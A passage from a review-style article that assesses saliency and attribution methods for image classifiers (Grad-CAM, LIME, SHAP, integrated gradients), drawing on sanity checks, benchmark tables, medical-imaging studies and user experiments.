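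The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the ranking of the pixels changed a good deal, but the maps still looked like the object because both methods multiply by the input. Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no trained network.

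This is strong evidence against using guided backpropagation to check what a network has learned. It is weaker evidence for the methods that passed, because a map of random noise, generated anew each time, would also pass.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the test. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained and a random network may both respond to the same pixels. A faithful method should then give similar maps for both, and would fail the test. Using tasks they designed themselves, Yona and Greenfeld found that some of the original conclusions may be due more to the data than to the methods.

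*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem in the networks. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. A feature map with large values in the lower layers is likely to keep contributing strongly to the output, even through random weights, so a correct explanation should stay partly the same. The paper also shows that uninformative explanation maps can score well. The test can therefore expose a method that barely responds to the network, but a larger change in the explanation map doesn't mean the explanation is better.

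### Planting the cause

Nobody knows which parts of an image most photo classifiers use, so some researchers build classifiers for which they do know. The wolf classifier of 2016 was an informal example. Yang and Kim (2019) did this systematically in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs onto photos of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Both networks receive the same pictures, but the dog matters far more to the first network's predictions, so a faithful method should give the dog a higher attribution for that network. They found that some methods were more likely than others to produce false positives, meaning high attributions for parts that mattered little.

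In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks on medical images and photos of dogs. They added a small tag, a stripe or a background blur to the training images of one class and confirmed that the networks had come to rely on it. The explanations were of little use to someone who didn't already know what to look for, especially when the planted signal was a blur, which has no clear location. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to the planted signal in networks that didn't rely on it.

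*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason for these false alarms. The researchers trained deep learning models to find out which factors drive attributed importance, such as how much a feature reveals about the label, whether it is new at test time, and how conspicuous it is. They conclude that conspicuousness matters and informativeness does not. A map might therefore highlight bright snow partly because it is bright.

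A model can use a feature that is uninformative by itself. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) criticises popular methods for giving importance to features that are independent of the prediction target. Suppose the brightness of an animal's fur depends on its species and on the lighting, while the brightness of a nearby wall depends only on the lighting. A good classifier can subtract the wall's brightness from the fur's to correct for the light. The wall's brightness alone carries no information about the species, but the classifier needs it for this correction, so an attribution that gives the wall a large negative score is faithful to the model. However, a reader could mistake that score for evidence about the animal. A radiologist could likewise reject a sound cancer detector because its map highlights healthy tissue, or accept a poor one because its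 map highlights a tumour.

Practical studies often skip this kind of test. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from 12,432 field images, and it labelled 99.5% of the test images correctly. They conclude from Grad-CAM maps that its predictions depend on the diseased parts of the leaves rather than the background. The maps are consistent with that, but Grad-CAM also highlighted the cat and the dog in the altered photo that VGG-16 called an airliner. Placing the same leaves on different backgrounds would test the claim more directly.

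### When methods disagree

When it isn't known which features a model used, a user can at least check whether different explanation methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often they conflict in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on tables, text and photos.

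For a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet photos, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked superpixels very similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. The gradient-based methods, which the researchers compared pixel by pixel, agreed far less. Part of this gap arises because a dozen large patches are easier to rank consistently than 50,000 pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP could also agree and both be wrong, because both hide superpixels and can share the errors that a bad fill causes.

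The three-region photo shows that two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. With the extra term $S(1-S)$, SHAP gives the snow 0.5 and the plain gradient gives it −0.3. Both are correct, since removing the snow lowers the score and slightly thinning it raises the score. A user who reads both values as "the importance of the snow" will wrongly conclude that they contradict each other.

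### When models disagree

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, by Re Depaolini and Hasson, tests this with networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. The researchers trained a small predictor on top of each of six pretrained networks, ten times per network, using 25 people's ratings of 1,367 images. They then made explanation maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks pixels at several scales.

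Several networks predicted human authenticity ratings well, reaching about 80% of the highest accuracy possible given how inconsistent the ratings were. For most of these networks, the explanation maps stayed similar across the ten training runs. Maps from different networks agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted about equally well. The two VGG networks had mainly learned to judge image quality, which tends to go along with authenticity.

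The stability within each network is less impressive than it sounds, because the pretrained part stayed fixed and only the small predictor changed. The weak agreement between networks is more important. It undermines the common practice of explaining one accurate network and concluding that people, or accurate models in general, rely on the same evidence. It doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful, since two networks can reach similar answers by different routes and each map may be accurate for its own network.

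*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose snow and a wolf's head nearly always occur together, so training can produce two equally accurate classifiers, one relying mostly on the snow and the other mostly on the head. A faithful ranking would put the snow first for one classifier and the head first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. So no ranking of these features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it places every feature above or below every other. One solution is to average over many models and treat the two features as tied. That describes what the data support, but someone auditing a single deployed classifier needs to know which feature that classifier relies on.

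Mikriukov and colleagues found that a model's explanations were less stable and less faithful for inputs on which the model was uncertain because it had seen too few similar cases. Most of their evidence comes from four tabular datasets, but they found the same pattern with a small convolutional network tested on photos of healthy and diseased tomato leaves. Explanations therefore deserve the least trust for unusual photos, which are often the ones users most want explained.

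### Comparing the two families on images

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) tested perturbation and gradient-based methods on the same image datasets (MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR). Its deletion test replaced pixels with black. The comparison includes XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over regions of the image.

| Method | Insertion: MNIST | Insertion: CIFAR | Insertion: ImageNet | Deletion: MNIST | Deletion: CIFAR | Deletion: ImageNet |
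|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.807 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.388 | 0.221 | 0.051 |
| RISE | 0.978 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.044 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.973 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.029 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.979 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.135 | 0.153 | 0.033 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.976 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| XRAI | 0.956 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.151 | 0.144 | 0.086 |

On ImageNet, the methods rank in almost the opposite order on insertion and deletion. RISE and XRAI are the best at insertion, but XRAI is the worst at deletion and RISE falls behind all three pixel-level methods. DeepLIFT is the best at deletion and nearly the worst at insertion. Scores also vary a lot around the averages. The reported spread for insertion is between 0.19 and 0.26 for every method, about as large as the gap between the best and worst methods.

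*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers an explanation for the reversal. Insertion starts from a black picture, so a map that spreads over a wide area soon reveals enough of the scene for the network to recognise it. Deletion rewards a sharp map that ranks the decisive spots highest, so they are removed first. In the paper's test of one perturbation method on 1,000 ImageNet photos with MobileNetV2, changing only the patch size improved one measure and worsened the other. The paper favours deletion because its first steps stay close to the original photo, while insertion begins far from it.

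LIME probably does poorly on small images partly because of its superpixels. A handwritten digit is a thin stroke on a uniform background, which is hard to divide into useful patches of similar colour, and LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same rank, even when the patch contains both stroke and background. On ImageNet, where superpixels suit the images better, LIME matched SmoothGrad on insertion and beat integrated gradients.

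The ranking also depends on the network. For example, SHAP clearly outperformed integrated gradients on max-plus networks for chest X-rays. The ranking similarly varies with conditions on tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found no attribution method that was best in every setting of a controlled benchmark, and recommends that software show users which method it applies and how faithful that method was in tests.

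Localisation scores, which Eshghi and colleagues list alongside deletion and insertion, can reverse the ranking again. They favour maps that cover the labelled object, while deletion scores favour maps that mark the pixels whose removal changes the output. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a map that highlights the snow would do better on deletion and worse on localisation than a map that highlights the wolf.

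## Which methods are used on images, and whether they help people

Most researchers who explain image predictions use Grad-CAM, at least in medicine, where several reviews have counted the methods used. Of the 32 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 used Grad-CAM or a close relative and two used SHAP. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found 47 studies that explained classifiers of mouth photographs, of which 31 used Grad-CAM, three used SHAP and one used LIME. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of explanation methods, of which 36 were Grad-CAM and six were SHAP.

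Researchers have practical reasons to choose Grad-CAM. It is fast, works with the convolutional networks that dominate medical imaging, and doesn't require the user to choose superpixels or a fill. Habit is another reason. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of what heart specialists think of AI explanations, notes that healthcare researchers tend to choose methods that are already popular, without comparing them systematically.

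### Grad-CAM for pixels, SHAP for measurements

The pattern changes with the type of scan. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024.

| Type of scan | Studies | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 46 | 19 | 3 |
| MRI | 104 | 30 | 22 |
| CT | 139 | 29 | 50 |

SHAP probably leads on CT because many models don't work on the pixels directly. In radiomics, researchers first measure the tumour's size, shape and texture, then feed the measurements to a model such as an ensemble of decision trees. SHAP scores each measurement and can score the patient's age or blood results on the same scale. Grad-CAM can't do this, because a tree ensemble has no feature maps. But a high SHAP score for "texture" doesn't show where in the scan the texture is.

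LIME and SHAP are also useful when a system combines networks with other kinds of model. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* lists a study that applied LIME to a system made of several networks, texture measurements and a tree ensemble. Another study used SHAP on a system that passed a network's features to a tree ensemble. Gradients can't pass through the trees in either system. Only 40 of the 213 studies in the review used any explanation method.

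Plant-disease researchers use both kinds of method. Mandal and colleagues describe earlier work that applied Grad-CAM to 2,152 potato images, and other work that applied LIME and SHAP to an ensemble of networks for four potato diseases. They criticise both pieces of work for presenting selected heat maps without measuring how well these matched experts' markings. They use Grad-CAM themselves to catch networks that rely on soil or lighting. Accuracy on test photos from the same collection can't reveal this problem, because those photos share the same soil and lighting patterns.

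Researchers have begun to explain vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a text. *Explaining Visual-Language Foundation Models for Histopathology* (2026) makes maps for three such models with a model-agnostic method, which has the advantage of treating all three alike, and compares the maps with specialists' annotations of tissue images. Researchers have also begun to explain models for whole microscope slides, which are so large that a model has to process thousands of patches and combine the results. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers widely use heat maps to check these models but have barely investigated whether the maps are valid.

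Anchors is rarely used. *Explainable AI in healthcare* lists it among the less common methods in 36 studies, behind SHAP (about 21 studies), Grad-CAM (about 12) and LIME (about 11), though only ten of the 36 studies were about imaging. The reviews of 3D scans and mouth photographs list no use of it. This fits the weaknesses described earlier, that a rule about one photo's superpixels doesn't carry over to the next photo and that the search is slow.

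Fotopoulos and colleagues found no validation of the explanations in 178 of the 371 studies. The most common form of validation, in 104 studies, was to ask doctors or other users whether the explanations made sense, which shows only that the explanations are plausible. Only ten studies relied on quantitative measures, and most of those measured the quality of the predictions rather than of the explanations.

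### Chest X-rays and radiologists' markings

Besides asking whether people approve of a map, researchers can measure whether it marks the same place as an expert. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) did this for seven methods, including Grad-CAM, on several networks, and tested radiologists on the same task. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods did consistently worse than the radiologists at locating ten common conditions.

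Saporta and colleagues found that the gap for Grad-CAM was largest on conditions that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of this, since a single cell can be larger than the whole abnormality. Its maps also matched the markings better when the network was more confident.

A map can also disagree with a radiologist because the network itself relies on the wrong part of the image, as when a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them. So the study is strong evidence against using these maps to show doctors where a disease is, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent what the network relies on.

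A later response was to build a network that needs no separate explanation method. *MedicalPatchNet* describes one that works patch by patch, and tests it on CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays with experts' outlines. It was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network. Averaged over ten conditions, it had a 0.907 chance of scoring a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition above one without it, compared with 0.908 for the ordinary network. Over all 14 conditions in a larger collection, the figures were 0.902 and 0.911. This supports Rudin's argument that developers can make image classifiers more readable without losing much accuracy.

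### Lymph nodes under the microscope

In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LIME and SHAP on images of tissue from breast cancer patients. Three convolutional networks had to decide whether a 96-by-96-pixel image had any cancer at its centre. All three did this well, and the best, EfficientNetB3, ranked a cancerous image above a healthy one 98.7% of the time.

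Costa da Silva used two versions of LIME. One averaged the maps from three superpixel algorithms, and the other summed the maps from seven regular grids of 9 to 576 squares. For SHAP, the study used DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's version of Deep SHAP, with 200 cancer-free images as the background.

The first measure in the table, given for EfficientNetB3, is the overlap between the map and pathologists' outlines, calculated as the area marked in both divided by the area marked in either. The second is faithfulness, which Costa da Silva measured by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with the image's average colour in 100 steps and averaging the fall in the score over the steps and the three networks.

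| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Average fall in score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, three superpixel algorithms | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, regular grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM, the most popular method in the reviews, came last on both measures of quality. Grad-CAM++ takes only 0.02 seconds longer per image, so there is little reason to prefer the original for tissue like this, where cancer often appears in small, scattered areas. An overlap of 0.52 is still modest. If the map and the outline have the same area, about two-thirds of each lies inside the other.

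The table gives limited evidence about model-agnostic methods. LIME is the only method in it that needs only the model's scores, since Deep SHAP passes its values through the network's layers. LIME was also at a disadvantage on faithfulness, because it hid regions with black while the test replaced pixels with the average colour. Even so, the better version of LIME didn't differ significantly in overlap from Grad-CAM++ or Deep SHAP.

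LIME gave every region a low weight when cancer filled the whole image. Costa da Silva treats this as a limitation of LIME, since hiding any one region leaves cancer visible in the others. The low weights can also be correct, because no single region is necessary for the prediction, just as neither input is necessary for "1 OR 1" to be true. A pathologist would still want to see all the regions marked.

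Costa da Silva measured overlap only on images that contained cancer and that the network had classified correctly. The results don't show what the maps look like when the network is wrong, which is when a pathologist most needs to notice a problem. Costa da Silva also found that more accurate networks had maps with higher overlap, and took this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of disease. That evidence is weak because it comes from only three networks, each counted once for every explanation method.

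The differences in time matter more on whole slides, which typically contain 10,000 to 50,000 such images. Grad-CAM++ would take 10 to 50 minutes per slide on one graphics processor, Deep SHAP about 40 to 200 hours, and the slower version of LIME about 90 to 440 hours. Costa da Silva therefore proposes running Grad-CAM++ on every image classified as cancer, Deep SHAP on request for uncertain ones, and LIME with regular grids for teaching, audits and talking to patients. No pathologist has tried this arrangement, and Costa da Silva says a study with pathologists must come before any clinical use.

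LIME's software may also need adapting to tissue images. Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues found that its default settings don't give stable, understandable explanations of these images, and used outlines of the cell nuclei to improve the explanations.

### A hospital's letter in the corner

Heat maps can suggest that a model relies on a shortcut, as LIME's maps did when they highlighted the snow behind the wolves. In medical images, the shortcut might be a mark that identifies the hospital, though a map won't always reveal it.

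Two hospitals supply chest X-rays to train a pneumonia classifier. Hospital A treats sicker patients and prints a letter in the corner of every X-ray, while Hospital B prints nothing. Let $C$ be 1 if the lungs show a cloudy patch and $M$ be 1 if the letter is there. The classifier's score is

$$f(C, M) = 0.1 + 0.3C + 0.5M$$

and the label is "pneumonia" when the score is at least 0.5. The last column gives the SHAP values, measured against a clear X-ray without a letter.

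| X-ray | Score | Label | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, cloudy patch | 0.9 | pneumonia | letter 0.5, patch 0.3 |
| Hospital A, clear lungs | 0.6 | pneumonia | letter 0.5 |
| Hospital B, cloudy patch | 0.4 | no pneumonia | patch 0.3 |
| Hospital B, clear lungs | 0.1 | no pneumonia | none |

On Hospital A's X-rays, the explanation reveals the fault. The formula has no interaction terms, so LIME without a penalty and integrated gradients would give the same numbers. Anchors would show the problem most clearly, because the letter alone is enough for the model to predict "pneumonia".

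The error in the third row is more dangerous. The classifier misses a case of pneumonia because the letter is absent, but the map highlights only the cloudy patch, as a doctor would hope. Attributions score what is in the image, so they can't mark something that isn't there. Someone who checked only Hospital B's X-rays would find nothing wrong with the maps. Pasting the letter into the corner of the X-ray would reveal the fault, because the score would jump from 0.4 to 0.9.

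Now suppose that Hospital A treats healthier patients, so the letter lowers the score for "pneumonia". LIME and SHAP would give it a negative weight, but Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero and would leave it out of the "pneumonia" map. A difference in contrast between two hospitals' machines is even harder to find because, like the blur that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted, it has no clear location.

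Studies of real networks often examine only the explanation maps. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Brima and Atemkeng (2024) explained networks trained on 3,064 brain scans and 19,820 chest X-rays. The X-rays came from several international testing sites, so the network could have used a shortcut like the hospital's letter. They report that Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and similar methods exposed biases in the networks, but they judged this by looking at the maps, and the X-rays had no expert outlines to compare them with. In one of their quantitative tests, which related the maps to the probability of the label, random maps sometimes scored higher than maps from established methods.

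Two methods can also suggest different problems with the same network. *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods* (Devireddy, 2025) applied four methods to a ResNet-50 network on pictures of seven species. For a coyote and an Egyptian cat, LIME and SHAP highlighted some of the background as well as the animal, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body and face. Devireddy takes the highlighted background as a sign of possible bias in the network, but it could equally come from regions that cover both fur and background, or from the fill. One could settle this by changing the backgrounds, but not by looking at more maps.

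### An experiment with three kinds of map

A method that does well on technical tests may still not help the people who look at its maps. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested this in an online experiment with 166 people, nearly all of whom had a degree in information or communication technology. About half had no experience with saliency maps. Each person saw only one kind of map, from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME.

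The participants judged a ResNet-50 network on 12 randomly chosen ImageNet labels. For each label, they saw three photos with their maps and estimated what percentage of such photos the network classified correctly. They then saw six more photos, without maps, and predicted which ones the network would get right. Afterwards they answered questions about trust and satisfaction.

The table compares their results with some of the mathematical measures for the same maps. "Inside the box" is the share of the map's total that falls within a box people drew around the object.

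| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photos | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Inside the box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People who saw Grad-CAM estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. On single photos, they did significantly better than the LIME group but not the guided backpropagation group. The differences were small, at two or three percentage points. Kares and colleagues had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best.

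The participants seem not to have noticed any difference. Trust and satisfaction were about the same in all three groups, and average satisfaction was close to 4 out of 5. Asking users how much they liked a method would therefore not have shown which one helped most.

The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the methods helped, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. ResNet-50 usually labels about three-quarters of ImageNet photos correctly. If the 72 test photos were typical, a participant who ignored the maps and always predicted that the model would be right would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, compared with 37% for the best group.

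### Whether the measures predicted what helped

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures, although randomising a network's upper layers barely changes its maps. Grad-CAM, the method that helped people most, scored best on only two, so a developer who chose by the number of best scores would have picked guided backpropagation instead.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within each group, people estimated accuracy better for labels whose maps scored well. Of the 21 combinations of measure and method, 12 showed a significant link, but only five of these were in the expected direction. In the other seven, better scores went with worse estimates. The most useful measures were deletion, which had the expected link for guided backpropagation and LIME, and the share inside the box, which had it for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Insertion had the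 opposite link for LIME.

These links are less certain than they look. The experiment used only 12 labels, so each measure had only 12 values per method. Some labels are also easier to judge than others for reasons unrelated to the maps, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between labels. The experiment gives good reason not to choose a method by these measures alone, but it can't establish which measure should replace a study with people.

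Other experiments only partly support these findings. In the research that Kares and colleagues review, Grad-CAM improved people's predictions about one of three classifiers and made no clear difference for the other two. Grad-CAM also beat LIME in a game-based experiment, but the two led to similar accuracy in a study of 20 people. A wider review found that only about half of the studies comparing explanations with no explanations, or with random ones, reported more trust, which helps only when the model is trustworthy.

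### Radiologists with and without maps

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger benefit. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

This result is hard to interpret because the radiologists always saw the images without maps first. They may have been faster and more accurate the second time partly because they had already seen the images. The maps also show where the model found something, so the improvement may come from a second opinion about the location. That would help even if the map was a poor account of how the model reached its answer. A fairer test would give half of the radiologists the maps first and include a condition with the model's answer but no map.

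Between three and five lesions in the study were missing from the maps or barely visible on them, typically because they were smaller than 3 millimetres or had low contrast. A radiologist who relied on the maps would be most likely to overlook these lesions.

Over-reliance of this kind means that people follow a model more often in cases where it is wrong. Kares and colleagues' task can't measure this, because participants judged the network instead of taking its advice. The nearest evidence comes from the Anchors study, where students who saw LIME's explanations were overconfident, but this is only indirect evidence that doctors might rely too much on heat maps.

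Explanations can also fail because they don't give doctors the information they need. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites early research in which AI explanations often didn't match what clinicians found useful or the way they worked. A map that outlines a tumour is little help to a radiologist if the difficulty is deciding whether the tumour is malignant.

### Matching methods to situations

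The table matches common situations to methods. The times for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LIME and Deep SHAP are from the lymph-node study, which used small images and a fast graphics processor. The time for Anchors is the average that Yu and colleagues measured on photos.

| Situation | Method | Time per image | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights available, thousands of images, regions are enough | Grad-CAM++ | 0.06 seconds | Best overlap with pathologists and second-best faithfulness on lymph nodes |
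| Weights available, people must judge how accurate a classifier is | Grad-CAM | 0.04 seconds | Best of three methods in the online experiment, by a small margin |
| Weights available, fine detail needed for a few images | Deep SHAP | 14 seconds | Best faithfulness on lymph nodes |
| Only scores available | LIME | 8 to 32 seconds | Property of the method: it needs no weights |
| Measurements or patient data alongside the image | SHAP | Depends on the model | Property of the method: one scale for all inputs. More common than Grad-CAM in CT studies |
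| A stated rule needed | Anchors | About 60 seconds | Property of the method: it returns a sufficient rule. Its user study didn't test rules about image regions |
| Possible shortcut | LIME or SHAP with negative scores shown, then edited images | As above, plus one run per edited image | Hospital-letter example: the map can miss a fault that editing reveals |
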